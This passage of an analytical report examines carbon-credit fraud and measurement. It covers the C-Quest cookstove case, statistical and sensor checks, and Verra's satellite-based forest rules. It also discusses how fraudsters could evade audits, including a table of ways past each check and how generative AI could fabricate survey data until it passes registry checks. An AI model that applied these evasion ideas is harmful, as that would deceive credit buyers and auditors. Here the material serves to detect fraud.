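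According to the government, before cancelling a certificate that a fuel supplier has used, the authorities would generally have to show that the supplier knew the certificate was unlawful. Heinze argues, however, that a supplier who used certificates from a non-existent project was at least grossly negligent, because it should have checked that the project was real. The research service found in June 2024 that no court had settled whether certificates remain valid after they are transferred to another account.

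Developers also had to provide a bank guarantee, which the agency could claim if certificates proved false and the developer did not replace them. Until December 2023, the agency calculated the guarantee from the market price that developers stated, with a minimum of €15 a tonne. It raised the minimum to €100 in January 2024, which lifted the lowest possible guarantee for a 120,000-tonne project from €1.8 million to €12 million. By November 2024, the agency had not claimed any guarantee.

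The government tightened the rules for the remaining projects when it closed the scheme. The same firm could no longer both validate and verify a project, at least two people had to attend each inspection, and at least one of them had to change between inspections. The agency's guidance also required project reports to include dated satellite images or geotagged photographs. But developers and auditors supplied these images, and none of the rule changes the government listed for parliament made the agency obtain its own.

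## The C-Quest cookstove case: false data at the source

A satellite can show whether a gas tank existed, but not whether a family in Malawi cooked on a particular stove last week. Cookstove developers survey households to find out, and the answers help determine how many credits the developers receive. C-Quest Capital, a Washington company that was among the largest developers of cookstove projects, has admitted falsifying its survey data. Verra has made the company cancel about five million credits.

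### How a stove earns credits

A cookstove project replaces open fires or inefficient stoves with stoves that need less wood. The calculation multiplies a few estimates:

credits per year = stoves in use × wood saved per stove × share of wood that does not regrow × carbon dioxide per tonne of wood

The third term, the non-renewable share, is the fraction of the burned wood whose carbon new trees do not reabsorb. Only this fraction counts, because saving the rest brings no lasting benefit.

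An audit report by Earthood (2024) on another developer's project in Guatemala gives realistic inputs. Households burned 14.08 kilograms of wood a day before the project and 8.87 kilograms with the new stove, a saving of about 1.9 tonnes a year. The non-renewable share of the wood was 79%. Burning a tonne of wood releases roughly 1.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a stove in daily use would earn about 2.6 credits a year.

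Suppose a developer claims these figures for 10,000 stoves, but the true values, invented here for illustration, are lower:

| | Claimed | True | Claimed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves in use | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1.25 |
| Wood saved per stove | 1.90 t | 1.27 t | 1.5 |
| Non-renewable share | 79% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Credits per year | 26,400 | 7,100 | 3.7 |

None of the three inputs is more than about twice its true value, but the developer receives 3.7 times too many credits.

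The wood saving is especially easy to inflate because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If the Guatemalan households had really burned 12.8 kilograms a day before the project, the reported 14.08 would be only 10% too high, but the saving and the credits would be 33% too high. A developer could therefore get a third more credits by slightly changing one survey answer, and the new answer would still look ordinary.

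### What C-Quest changed

On 2 October 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and US prosecutors announced their cases together. C-Quest, a subsidiary of CQC Impact Investors, settled with the SEC and CFTC and admitted their findings. C-Quest's former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Prosecutors also charged Kenneth Newcombe, the founder and former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, who had led the team that compiled the carbon data. Newcombe denies the allegations, and the company's admissions do not bind him or Goswami.

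The SEC's *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024) contains the company's main admissions. C-Quest manipulated the fuel surveys to make the new stoves appear to save more wood. It reported that 100% of stoves were in use when the true rate was typically lower. In one project, its own data showed that the stoves fell short of the 25% minimum efficiency and so should have earned no credits, but the company submitted a result slightly above 25%.

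*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how C-Quest executives allegedly changed some of the fuel figures. It reports that surveys of two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia in August 2021 showed about half the reductions that C-Quest had expected. Newcombe allegedly wrote, "This is a disaster for us." Goswami allegedly replied later that the only option left was to "revise" the results. The executives allegedly enlisted an outsider to fill in survey forms that matched the new numbers.

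The civil complaint in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kenneth Newcombe* (2024) describes a similar episode in September 2022. Newcombe allegedly gave an employee a higher target for credits per household, and the employee warned that the data would have to be altered to reach it. According to the complaint, staff then altered the data and checked with Newcombe that the new result was high enough.

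The usage figures were vulnerable because C-Quest typically surveyed a small number of households and applied the result to the whole project. Suppose it had installed 10,000 stoves and visited 100 homes, where 30 stoves were broken or missing. An honest report would claim 7,000 working stoves. If staff repaired or replaced those 30 and recorded them as working all along, the company could claim 10,000. At 2.6 credits per stove, the extra 3,000 stoves would bring in nearly 8,000 undeserved credits a year.

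Prosecutors and the CFTC allege that C-Quest rebuilt stoves in its samples. The company has admitted that its training materials included instructions for surveyors to visit extra households to make up for those with missing or broken stoves, and that staff screened some households in advance to make sure they were using their stoves.

### How the false data passed the audit

C-Quest's field staff sent their data to Goswami's team, which packaged it for the auditors. The SEC says the auditors "verified the data shared by" that team. The auditors could check that the spreadsheet matched the survey forms and that the formula was right, but these checks would not expose a false form that matched a false spreadsheet. The US authorities describe the auditors as recipients of the false data, not as participants in the fraud. They don't say how many homes the auditors visited or who chose them.

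That choice could have mattered a lot. In the example of the 30 repairs, an auditor who returned to the same 100 homes would find 100 working stoves. A second team making the kind of repeat visit used in Gujarat would catch the deception only if it drew a new random sample.

C-Quest also influenced the rules. In the CFTC's *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024), the company admits that it helped create the methodology for its cookstove projects. Newcombe sat on Verra's board until the end of 2023, according to Verra's *C-Quest Capital statement*. Down To Earth's *Discredited again* reports that he proposed the methodology to Verra while on the board, and quotes the indictment's claim that he expected it to bring the company more credits. Proposing a favourable methodology is not fraud, and other developers could use it too.

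The fraud came to light because several C-Quest employees raised concerns in mid-2023 about discrepancies in the data. The board heard of these concerns that December. The company investigated, replaced Newcombe, and reported its findings to Verra and the US authorities. Prosecutors declined to charge the company partly because it had disclosed misconduct they did not already know about. An outside investor had not noticed the problem. According to the SEC, the investor, a private equity firm, committed $250 million on the basis of the false figures, paid $170 million of it, and later wrote down its stake by about $100 million.

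### Five million credits, and what happened to the people

C-Quest told the SEC that it had wrongly received about six million credits from 27 projects, roughly 30% of its total. Verra found that one of the 27 had never been registered. It had reviewed 22 of the other 26 when it announced its results, and found that those 22 had received 5,004,915 excess credits, which C-Quest cancelled. They had received 15.8 million credits in all, about 1.5 times as many as Verra now considers correct.

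Two projects in Malawi account for two thirds of the excess. Verra's revised figures for them are 53% and 54% of the original claims. These figures fit the alleged emails about surveys that showed only half the expected reductions, although prosecutors didn't identify the projects in their announcement.

When C-Quest announced the problem in June 2024, it said it believed all the credits its customers had bought were valid. Four months later, it admitted to the CFTC that it had sold credits obtained by deception.

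| | Position in the US cases | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C-Quest | Admitted the findings of the SEC and CFTC | $1 million penalty, no prosecution, bankruptcy filing in February 2025 |
| Jason Steele | Pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges | Cooperating with the authorities; no sentence reported |
| Kenneth Newcombe | Charged with fraud and sued by the CFTC; denies the allegations | Trial delayed |
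| Tridip Goswami | Charged with fraud | Trial delayed |

A judge postponed the trial of both men in December 2024 because Newcombe was having cancer treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health* (2025) reported that the next court conference was set for 2026. No verdict or dismissal appears to have been reported since. As of May 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* listed nothing after the indictment, but it also omitted the postponement, so it may have been missing later steps too.

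Newcombe's spokesperson has said that the accusations are part of a scheme by Vision Ridge Partners, a C-Quest investor, to take over the company. The blog post *C-Quest files for bankruptcy*, by the offsetting critic reddmonitor, reports that Bridge Carbon, a new company controlled by Vision Ridge's founder, acquired 1.5 million of the stoves. The acquisition gives the spokesperson's claim some context, but it does not account for Steele's guilty plea.

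### More excess credits without any fraud

Verra's corrected figures are the number of credits its methodology allows when the data are reported honestly, not an estimate of the tonnes the stoves actually saved.

In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) made such an estimate for a sample of other projects. They compared the values produced under five methodologies, such as those for stove use, fuel consumption and the non-renewable share, with values from published research. On average, the projects had received 9.2 times too many credits. This result does not depend on anyone having lied, because the rules allowed developers to choose generous values. The study is also the main evidence behind the cookstove ratio of 9.3 derived earlier from Probst and colleagues, so the two figures are not independent.

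The average of 9.2 may not apply to C-Quest, but even a much lower ratio would mean that the methodology produced more excess credits than the fraud did. Verra cancelled 5.0 million credits, and the reviewed projects kept about 10.8 million. If only half of the credits they kept represented real reductions, the other 5.4 million would be excess credits that even a perfect fraud detector would not have removed.

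Verra has since adopted a new cookstove methodology, VM0050, which tightens the rules for estimating fuel use and the non-renewable share of that fuel. Earthood's *Methodology assessment report for energy efficiency and fuel switch measures in cookstoves* states that Verra contracted the firm to assess the methodology. The stricter values will reduce credits for all developers, but they won't prevent a developer from inventing survey answers.

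### What software could have caught

The reported usage rate of 100% should have attracted attention. If 90% of stoves are in use, the chance that every stove in a random sample of 100 is in use is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Even if the true rate were 99%, only about a third of such samples would show 100% usage, and a run of surveys with that result would be very unlikely. An auditor or a registry could do this calculation in a spreadsheet, without AI.

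Other checks would suit other parts of the scheme, with varying success:

| Practice | Status | Check that might reveal it | How it could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting that every stove was in use | Admitted | Compare the rate with similar projects | Report 92% |
| Replacing households that had no working stove | Admitted | Compare the homes visited with a list the registry drew beforehand | Repair the stoves first |
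| Submitting figures that differed from the company's own data | Admitted | Compare them with a copy sent directly from the field | Enter false answers in the field |
| Having an outsider fill in false forms | Alleged | Look for repeated answers, phone numbers or locations | Vary every form |
| Repairing stoves in the sample | Alleged | Compare repair records with the survey dates | Keep no repair records |

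Software could also look for households that appear in more than one project, which might expose a developer who claimed the same kitchen twice. Prosecutors allege that C-Quest sometimes claimed stoves that nobody had installed, and installed others in suburbs although the project covered only rural areas. Accurate coordinates would reveal the suburban stoves, but an invented stove can have plausible coordinates, because a satellite image will show a house there but not what is in its kitchen.

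Fuel sales are a good check on claims about gas, ethanol or electric stoves. If a developer claims that 10,000 families cook with gas and the local distributor sells only enough gas for 3,000, something is wrong. C-Quest's stoves mostly burned wood, which rural families often gather themselves, so there may be no sales to compare.

The most useful change would probably be to send each survey answer straight from the surveyor's phone to the registry, with the time and location. The alleged alterations of 2022 were made after the survey, so the altered data would have conflicted with the registry's copy. C-Quest instead promised to survey enough households for its estimates to be within 5% of the true value with 95% confidence. Calyx Global's *Controversy and accountability in C-Quest Capital cookstove projects* responded that no improvement in measurement can counteract malfeasance. That is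 true of larger samples, which reduce only chance errors, but direct uploads would at least have forced the company to falsify the data earlier and involve more people in the field.

### Cheaper forgeries

The alleged false forms from Malawi and Zambia are an example of fabricated audit evidence in the carbon market, but the US authorities' accounts don't mention AI. The executives allegedly had a person fill in the forms. People who invent hundreds of answers tend to repeat themselves or choose round numbers, and software can look for these patterns.

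Generative AI would make the habits easier to avoid. A developer could ask a model to write 400 interviews in which wood use varies with family size, some people complain about the smoke and 7% of stoves are broken. The developer could add photographs of kitchens that don't exist. It could also run the registry's checks, if it knew them, and revise the data until the data passed.

In an experiment reported in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys while keeping to an invented personality. The agent passed 99.8% of the questions designed to catch inattentive or automated respondents. Field surveys are harder to fake because a surveyor is supposed to meet the household, but this doesn't protect against a developer who employs the surveyor and wants false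 results.

Language models also make forgery easier to keep secret. C-Quest's scheme involved executives, data staff, surveyors and at least one outsider, and it ended because some employees objected. If one person with a language model can produce the whole file, fewer people will know about the forgery and be able to report it.

Financial auditors have faced the same problem without AI. Auditors of the German payments company Wirecard relied on documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts in the Philippines. The fraud collapsed in 2020 when the banks said the documents were false. For a cookstove project, the equivalent check is to contact households without going through the developer. In 2024, Washington Post reporters visited hundreds of homes in C-Quest's projects and, according to reddmonitor, struggled to find anybody still using the stoves. The homes were not a random sample, and some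 stoves may have worked when C-Quest claimed credits for them, but the visits did not depend on the company's data.

### What a sensor can measure

A temperature logger attached to a stove records when it is hot. If a stove has been cold for five months, the record will still show that even if someone repairs the stove on the day of the survey. Sensors also record how people cook when no researchers are present. In a study in Uganda, *Using unobtrusive sensors to measure and minimize Hawthorne effects* (2017), Simons, Beltramo and colleagues found that families used their efficient stoves more, and open fires less, while researchers were there to weigh the wood, then partly returned to their old habits. Even an honest survey can therefore overstate the savings if it is short, and data from a discreet sensor can correct the estimate.

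But a hot stove does not prove that a family has saved wood. The old fire may still be burning next to it, as it was in many homes in the Indian trial described earlier, so the fire needs a sensor too. Meters on gas or electric stoves give better evidence because they record how much energy is used. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya found that the Gold Standard methodology that requires such measurements over-credited projects by a factor of only 1.5.

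In the example of the 10,000 stoves, an accurate record of use would cut the over-crediting ratio from 3.7 to 3.0. Accurate measurements of the wood saved would reduce it to 2.0. The rest comes from the non-renewable share, which depends on how fast the surrounding forest grows back. A sensor in a kitchen cannot measure that, or show what a family would have cooked on without the project.

Developers can misuse sensors much as C-Quest misused surveys. They could install sensors only in households that like the stove, or put ten on one stove in a busy canteen. Software might detect ten identical temperature records, but not a biased choice of households. If the data pass through the developer's own server, an AI model could also generate convincing records for stoves that don't exist. To prevent this, the registry would need to receive the readings directly, choose the households itself and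 sometimes check that each sensor is still in place.

Missing data are a subtler problem, because sensors break, run out of power and lose their connection. Suppose that of 100 sensors, 65 show regular cooking, 10 show none and 25 send no data. A developer who excludes those 25 can report that 65 of 75 stoves, or 87%, are in use. If the 25 stoves have been thrown away, the true figure is 65%. C-Quest's surveyors were told to make up for missing stoves by visiting other homes. Software that automatically excludes sensors with no data would have much the same effect without anyone giving that instruction.

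## Satellite data inside the new forest rules

A cookstove developer can leave out households whose sensors have stopped sending data. A cleared forest is harder to hide, because satellites photograph the whole region, including land outside the project. Two Verra rules now use these images to calculate credits. VM0048, for projects that prevent deforestation, stops developers from choosing a reference area, but it still forecasts the baseline from past forest loss. VM0047, for tree planting, measures the baseline on similar land during the project, but it lets developers choose who supplies the satellite data.

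### VM0048: one forecast for the whole jurisdiction

Verra released VM0048 in November 2023 to replace the forest rules that had produced such high baselines. In ICVCM's *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025), the oversight body approved it only for unplanned deforestation, such as clearing by farmers, ranchers and settlers. Developers must also use an accompanying module, Verra's *VMD0055 Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (2024), which divides the work between Verra and the developer:

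1. A data provider hired by Verra measures how much forest a whole jurisdiction, usually a country or a state, lost over about ten years. Another provider reviews the result.
2. A provider makes a simple risk map based only on distance to the forest edge. It then makes at least two alternatives that use other factors, such as nearby roads.
3. The provider fits each model to one part of the ten years, tests it on another part and selects the best. Clark Labs' *UDef-ARP*, the software for this step, then refits the chosen model to the full period and predicts how many hectares each pixel will lose per year.
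4. Verra adds up the pixels inside the project and gives the developer the total as its baseline. It does the same for the surrounding forest, where the developer must watch for displaced clearing.
5. The developer estimates how much carbon a cleared hectare releases, measures the actual loss during the project and calculates the credits.

Suppose a state has 10 million hectares of forest and lost an average of 50,000 hectares a year, or 0.5%. The risk map puts the 10,000-hectare forest from the first example at 1.4 times the average risk, so its baseline is 0.7% a year, or 70 hectares. Under the old rules, its developer predicted a loss of 200 hectares. The observed loss was 50 hectares, so the avoided loss the developer can claim drops from 150 hectares to 20, the correct figure in that example.

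Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by a carbon rating agency, explains that each project gets a share of the jurisdiction's expected deforestation. Developers can no longer each assume that their own forest would have been cleared far more than its neighbours, or try several mapping algorithms and keep the one that gives the highest baseline. Calyx Global also found that Verra's maps agree closely with its own assessments. That is encouraging, but the two use many of the same variables, so they could share the same mistakes.

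### From an image to tonnes of carbon

A satellite image records how much light each patch of ground reflects at different wavelengths. To turn it into a forest map, analysts label a sample of pixels as forest or non-forest and train a model to classify the rest. They then look for pixels that changed from forest to non-forest.

Developers' maps typically compare two dates, so they can miss a patch of forest that was cleared and grew back in between. The European Union's map follows each pixel through the whole series of images and counts such disturbances. Swinfield and colleagues suggest this is one reason the EU map showed more forest loss than the developers' maps.

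Sparse forest is difficult for either method because a pixel of dry woodland may contain more grass than trees. Verra's *Status of VMD0055-Compliant Jurisdictional Maps of Allocated Deforestation Risk* gives this as the reason the registry is changing how it maps Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia.

Estimating the carbon takes a longer chain of models. Field crews measure tree trunks and heights in sample plots. An equation that other researchers fitted to trees they felled and weighed converts these sizes into biomass, the dry weight of the trees. An aircraft then scans a larger area with lidar, which times laser pulses to measure the forest's height and structure. One model relates the scans to biomass in the plots, and another relates satellite images to the scans. The second model can then estimate biomass wherever there are images.

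About half of dry biomass is carbon, and a tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A hectare with 218 tonnes of biomass therefore holds the equivalent of about 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the figure in the first example.

Ordinary images show mainly the top of the canopy. Once the crowns have closed, a forest can add a great deal of wood without looking different from above, a problem called saturation. Radar penetrates further, but some radar signals also level off in dense forest. Huang (2026), in *Why nature-based projects get overcredited*, writes that estimates from canopy reflectance tend to be too high in young forests and too low in dense, mature ones. Huang works for Isometric, a competitor of Verra that requires field measurements, so the article is partly an argument for Isometric's own rules. Errors in these directions would give a mature forest too few credits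 and could give a young plantation too many.

Lidar avoids much of the saturation, but its estimates can still be far off. In *Direct Estimation of Tree Volume and Aboveground Biomass Using Deep Regression*, Pourdelan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on computer-generated forest plots whose wood volume was known exactly. The networks' estimates from laser scans of real forest differed from field measurements by 2% to 20%. The usual approach, which picks out individual trees and converts their size into biomass, gave results 27% to 85% below the field measurements, as did FullCAM, an Australian carbon accounting model. These figures come from laser scans of particular sites, and a satellite map would probably be even less accurate.

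### Why more pixels don't remove every error

A biomass map can be poor for a single pixel and still give a good average for a whole project. If the errors are independent, some pixels will be too high and others too low, and the error in the average shrinks:

error in the average = error in one pixel / √(number of independent pixels)

A 10,000-hectare project contains about 111,000 pixels, each measuring 30 by 30 metres. The table uses invented sizes for three kinds of error to show what happens to each.

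| Kind of error | Error in one pixel | Error in the project's average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every pixel | 40% | 0.1% |
| Shared within blocks of 100 hectares | 40% | 4% |
| Shared by the whole map | 10% | 10% |

The last error is the smallest in any one pixel but by far the largest in the average. It could arise if the equation for converting tree size into biomass came from a different kind of forest, or if all the training plots were in easily reached places. A better neural network would reproduce this bias more closely. Measuring trees inside the project can reveal it, and Huang reports that Isometric requires such measurements at least every five years.

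Sylvera, a rating agency that also sells satellite data, says its biomass map covers every year since 2000 in 30-metre pixels, each with its own uncertainty estimate. The company has scanned more than 250,000 hectares with lidar to support the map. These estimates are useful, but users can't simply average them to get the uncertainty for a whole project, because that also depends on how much of the error neighbouring pixels share.

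Avoided forest loss is the baseline minus the observed loss, so the remaining errors in those two areas are larger relative to the result. Suppose the baseline is 70 hectares, give or take 10, and the observed loss is 50 hectares, give or take 5. If the two errors are independent, the avoided loss is 20 hectares, give or take √(10² + 5²), or about 11, which is an uncertainty of 56%. Adding an independent 10% error in the carbon per hectare raises it only to 57%. For a project with a small effect, a more accurate biomass map would therefore reduce the uncertainty much less than more accurate estimates of the two areas. Calyx Global warns that VM0048's credit calculation does not include all the uncertainty in its risk maps.

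### Two maps in one subtraction

Under VM0048, Verra's provider measures the forest loss behind the baseline, but the developer still measures the project's own loss, which Verra subtracts from the baseline. If the developer's map misses clearing, only the project's figure falls, which can lead to over-crediting. Under the old rules, developers usually mapped both the reference area and the project, so a map that missed clearing would lower both figures and the errors would partly cancel.

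In the older projects, developers' maps showed a median of 58% of the clearing on the EU map. If that happened in the example, the developer would report 29 hectares of loss instead of 50, and the claim would be 41 hectares instead of 20, even though Verra's baseline was correct.

This is close to a worst case, because the two sets of maps roughly agreed when the EU figures counted only lasting clearance. Auditors will also check the developer's figures. But using the same map and definition for both figures in the subtraction would remove the risk, and here satellite analysis could reduce over-crediting directly. Under the old rules, errors in mapping the project added little to the excess.

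Developers also still choose the figure for carbon per hectare. Calyx Global intends to compare the figures that projects in the same ecosystem use, which should make unusually high ones easy to spot. The comparison would not reveal an overestimate shared by all the projects.

### Forecasts released after the fact

VM0048 assumes that deforestation will continue at its past average. Verra's *Activity Data Availability* lists the years each forecast is based on and the years it covers. Verra released some of the final data when the forecast period was already over or nearly over.

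| Jurisdiction | Past losses from | Baseline covers | Final data released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mato Grosso and Pará, Brazil | 2009–2018 | 2019–2024 | June 2025 |
| Peru | 2010–2019 | 2020–2025 | November 2025 |
| Acre, Brazil | 2011–2020 | 2021–2026 | January 2026 |
| Amazonas, Brazil | 2013–2022 | 2023–2028 | January 2026 |

The rule uses a forecast even though satellites had already photographed the forests in Mato Grosso and Pará throughout the six years that the baselines were meant to predict. Developers need to estimate their future income before they invest, which justifies publishing forecasts but not issuing credits against them. Swinfield and colleagues point out that basing credits on observed losses in comparable forests would not delay payment, because developers already have to wait for the project's own losses to be measured. Some of the researchers founded or are trustees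 of an initiative that promotes scientific methods in these markets, so they have an interest in the change, but the argument about timing is still sound.

Forecasting could cause large crediting errors. According to Swinfield and colleagues, deforestation in jurisdictions without projects has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. Much smaller differences matter too. If deforestation in the example fell by a fifth across the state, the forest would have lost 56 hectares without the project instead of the predicted 70. The project's real benefit would be 6 hectares, but it would still claim 20, an over-crediting ratio of 3.3. If deforestation rose by a fifth, the real benefit would be 34 hectares and the project would receive too few credits.

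Both errors seem possible in the Brazilian Amazon. The first baselines for Mato Grosso and Pará use losses from before the surge under President Bolsonaro, so they may be too low for the surge years. The next baselines, for 2025 to 2029, will use the average for 2015 to 2024, which includes the surge. Calyx Global notes that deforestation has been declining in parts of the Amazon, and a ten-year average would overstate future losses there. Verra's shorter validity period, six years instead of ten, at least limits how long a bad forecast can stay in use.

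Swinfield and colleagues worry that projects and jurisdictions won't join at random. If they did, forecasts that were too high would tend to offset those that were too low. Under ART TREES, a separate standard for crediting whole jurisdictions, a government that expects deforestation to fall, perhaps because it is about to enforce its forest laws, has the most to gain by enrolling. The prospect of enrolling could also encourage extra clearing beforehand, which would raise the average.

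Individual developers have a similar choice under VM0048 because they decide where to put their projects. The risk map is a spatial model made in advance. This kind of model caused trouble under the old rules, although developers no longer run it themselves. Calyx Global objects that the maps are based mainly on land cover and don't account for differences in how people use the land. A map may therefore show a well-protected state reserve as being under the same threat as the open forest next to it.

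Suppose the map predicts that two forests will each lose 0.7% a year. The first is on public land that settlers can easily occupy, and would lose 1.2%. The second has a private owner with secure title, and would lose 0.2%. The map is right on average, but a developer who enrols only the second forest can claim credit for 0.5% a year without doing anything. Verra offers a coarse version of each map for free so that developers can assess possible projects, and local people often know which forests are safer than they look. Adding data on land ownership to the map would reduce this opportunity, but developers would still have an incentive to look for whatever the map left out.

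### VM0047: comparing planted land with its neighbours

Measurement is easier under VM0047 in one respect, because the credits depend on tree growth that has already happened. This allows a project to be compared with similar land over the same years, much as independent evaluators do for protected forests.

Verra's *VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation, v1.1* offers two approaches. The census-based approach is for planting that doesn't change how people use the land, and it has no satellite comparison. The area-based approach uses a stocking index, a number calculated from satellite data that rises as vegetation gets denser. It works roughly as follows:

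1. The developer divides the project into plots and identifies a donor pool, an area outside the project with similar attributes.
2. Software finds the plots in the donor pool that most resemble each project plot. Verra's *VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation, v1.0* requires it to compare at least the starting index and the index in earlier years.
3. Satellites track the index on both sets of plots, at least once a year.
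4. The developer estimates the carbon gained in the project, then deducts the share that the control plots suggest would have accumulated anyway.

In simplified form, before deductions for leakage and reversals:

credits = carbon gained × (1 − index growth on control plots / index growth in the project)

If the project gains 100,000 tonnes, and the index rises by 20 points there and by 5 on the control plots, the deduction is 25% and the developer receives 75,000 credits. An index that reads 10% too high everywhere doesn't change the deduction, because the error cancels when the control plots' rise is divided by the project's. But an error that affects only the project does change it. If young trees look denser from above than they are, and the project's index rises by 25 points instead of 20, the deduction falls to 20% and the developer receives 80,000 credits.

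The comparison with control plots improves on VM0048. If a wet decade helps vegetation everywhere, or farmers across the region abandon their pastures, the control plots will show it. But trees that a timber company had already decided to plant would also score much higher on the stocking index than the neighbouring pasture. The index doesn't show the company's plans, so software could find a perfect match for the land and still fail to detect that the project would have happened without credits.

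Version 1.1 also allows projects in some existing forests, where saturation is a bigger problem. In Verra's *VM0047 v1.1 Summary of Public Consultation*, the oil company Shell supported the change but said growth there might be harder to measure with the index. Verra replied that developers must show a significant correlation between the index and the weight of the trees above ground.

An index can have a statistically significant correlation with biomass and still predict it poorly. With 400 field plots, a correlation of 0.1 would be significant at the usual 5% level, although the index would explain only 1% of the variation in biomass. An index can also correlate well across the full range from grassland to forest but barely respond to growth in the densest forest. A more informative test would measure how well the index predicts changes in biomass in the kind of forest the project contains.

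### Who chooses the data provider

In May 2026 Verra announced that it had vetted three companies, Sylvera, Kanop and Chloris Geospatial, to supply stocking-index data for VM0047. Developers may get the data from one of these companies or another provider, or use their own.

| | VM0048 | VM0047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the provider | Verra | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer pays Verra a set fee, and the provider gets a share | The developer, if it buys the data |
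| Can the developer compare results? | No, there is one final map per jurisdiction | Yes, if it obtains data from several providers |

Verra has chosen Agresta, Space Intelligence and a partnership of TerraCarbon and Clark University's mapping centre as providers for VM0048, and assigns them jurisdictions under five-year agreements. Verra's *New Project Activity Data Allocation (PADA) Fee for REDD Projects* sets the developer's fee at $10,000 plus 25 cents per hectare, up to $150,000. The developer of the 10,000-hectare forest would pay $12,500 whether its baseline was 70 hectares or 200. This removes the direct link between a generous map and a provider's income. The arrangement resembles the random assignment and central payment in Gujarat, except that Verra doesn't assign the work at random.

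Some weaker conflicts of interest remain, because the providers depend on Verra for further work and Verra earns most of its income from issuing credits. Staff of TerraCarbon and Clark Labs also contributed to VMD0055, and most of the authors who criticized West's unfavorable evaluation of forest projects worked for Space Intelligence. None of this shows that the providers' maps are biased, and firms with the right expertise are scarce, but these ties make outside review of the maps more important.

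Developers can also influence the maps a little. They may submit data, which a third party reviews, and they have three weeks to report errors in a provisional map. A developer would naturally report only the errors that lowered its baseline. Once Verra has allocated a baseline, the developer can pay to change the project's area by up to 20%, which might let it drop land with little predicted loss. VMD0055 requires developers to justify changes made before registration and show that they are conservative, but the strength of this safeguard depends largely on how strictly auditors apply it.

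The incentives under VM0047 are stronger, and they can cause over-crediting even if every provider is honest. Suppose three providers each estimate a project's credits, and their errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%. If the developer picks one provider before seeing any results, the expected error is zero. If it gets all three estimates and submits the highest, the expected excess is about 8.5%, because the highest of three such estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. With five estimates, the excess would be nearly 12%. Random errors would otherwise cancel out across many projects, but choosing the highest estimate each time biases the total upward.

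The providers use some of the same satellites, so their errors probably overlap, which would reduce the gain from shopping around. Buying several data sets also costs money. But developers could vary the donor pool or match on more characteristics, and software makes these changes easy to test. Verra and an auditor review the data for every project, including data from vetted providers. They can check the calculation they receive, but they wouldn't know about the ones the developer discarded unless it had to disclose them.

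Data providers have to win customers among developers. Sylvera's *Earth Analytics* advertises its data with the line "Optimize credit issuance with precision". Optimizing could just mean avoiding delays and errors, and Sylvera also has a reputation to protect with the buyers who pay for its ratings. But it could end up rating projects whose benchmarks rely on its own data. Sylvera reported that its method demonstrated additionality in several scenarios in a pilot with the developer The Green Branch. A better test would include projects known not to be additional.

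Verra could assign providers for VM0047 as it does for VM0048, or require developers to commit to a provider, donor pool and matching method before any results exist. Huang reports that Isometric selects the control plots and calculates the baseline itself.

### When people adapt to the satellites

People who clear land may also change their behaviour once they know what the satellites can detect. Brazil's official map of Amazon deforestation left out clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, and in the 2000s the authorities began using it to police landowners. In *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (2017), Richards, Arima and colleagues argue, on evidence they call suggestive, that this encouraged people to clear forest in ways and places that the map missed. Small clearings could also have become more common for other reasons, such as enforcement that stopped large ranchers but not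 small farmers.

VM0048's full maps have pixels of 25 to 30 metres, less than a tenth of a hectare, so a clearing is harder to hide. Removing the largest trees while leaving the canopy mostly intact would be more difficult to detect, and the pixel might still count as forest. A project that paid villagers according to the deforestation on its map would give them a reason to thin the forest instead of clearing it. The map would show less deforestation while the forest lost carbon. Field plots could reveal this, particularly if the villagers didn't know where the plots were.

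Tree planters could adapt to a stocking index in a similar way, by choosing species that quickly form a dense canopy but hold little wood. This would raise the project's index, and so reduce the deduction for growth on the control plots, without raising the carbon that field crews measured.

### The credits so far

Verra (2026) approved the first 230,120 credits under VM0047 on 20 April 2026 for Brazil Cerrado 1, which combines native restoration with managed forestry on degraded pasture. Its developer expects the project to remove about 364,000 tonnes a year over twenty years.

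VM0048 had produced no credits by mid-April 2026, two and a half years after its release. In November 2024, S&P Global had reported that it could yield about 300 million credits in its first crediting period. The maps took longer than planned, and Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support* reported in 2025 that none of the 13 regional maps originally planned had appeared in final form.

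Calyx Global counts 97 existing projects that must switch to the new rule. Each must switch at its first verification after the final map for its jurisdiction has been available for six months. A developer who sees from the map that its baseline will fall can therefore use those six months to request one more verification under the old rules. Some projects have acted early enough to avoid the new maps. Of the projects seeking verification in April, only three of five in Peru were going to use the maps, and probably none of four in Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia. Calyx Global writes that some projects were unable or unwilling to wait for the maps, so they may not all have been trying to avoid a lower baseline.

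For 15 established projects in Brazil, Calyx Global estimates that the new maps would reduce credits by about 40% on average. Almost half of the projects could lose 50% or more, some could lose over 90%, and a few could gain. Even a cut this large may not be enough. The typical project in the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues claimed 4.1 times what the evidence supported. A 40% cut would bring that ratio to about 2.5, and removing all the excess would take a cut of about 76%. The two groups of projects are not the same, however, and Calyx Global's average doesn't show whether the largest cuts fall on the projects with the most excess credits.

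## AI agents and automated checks on certification platforms

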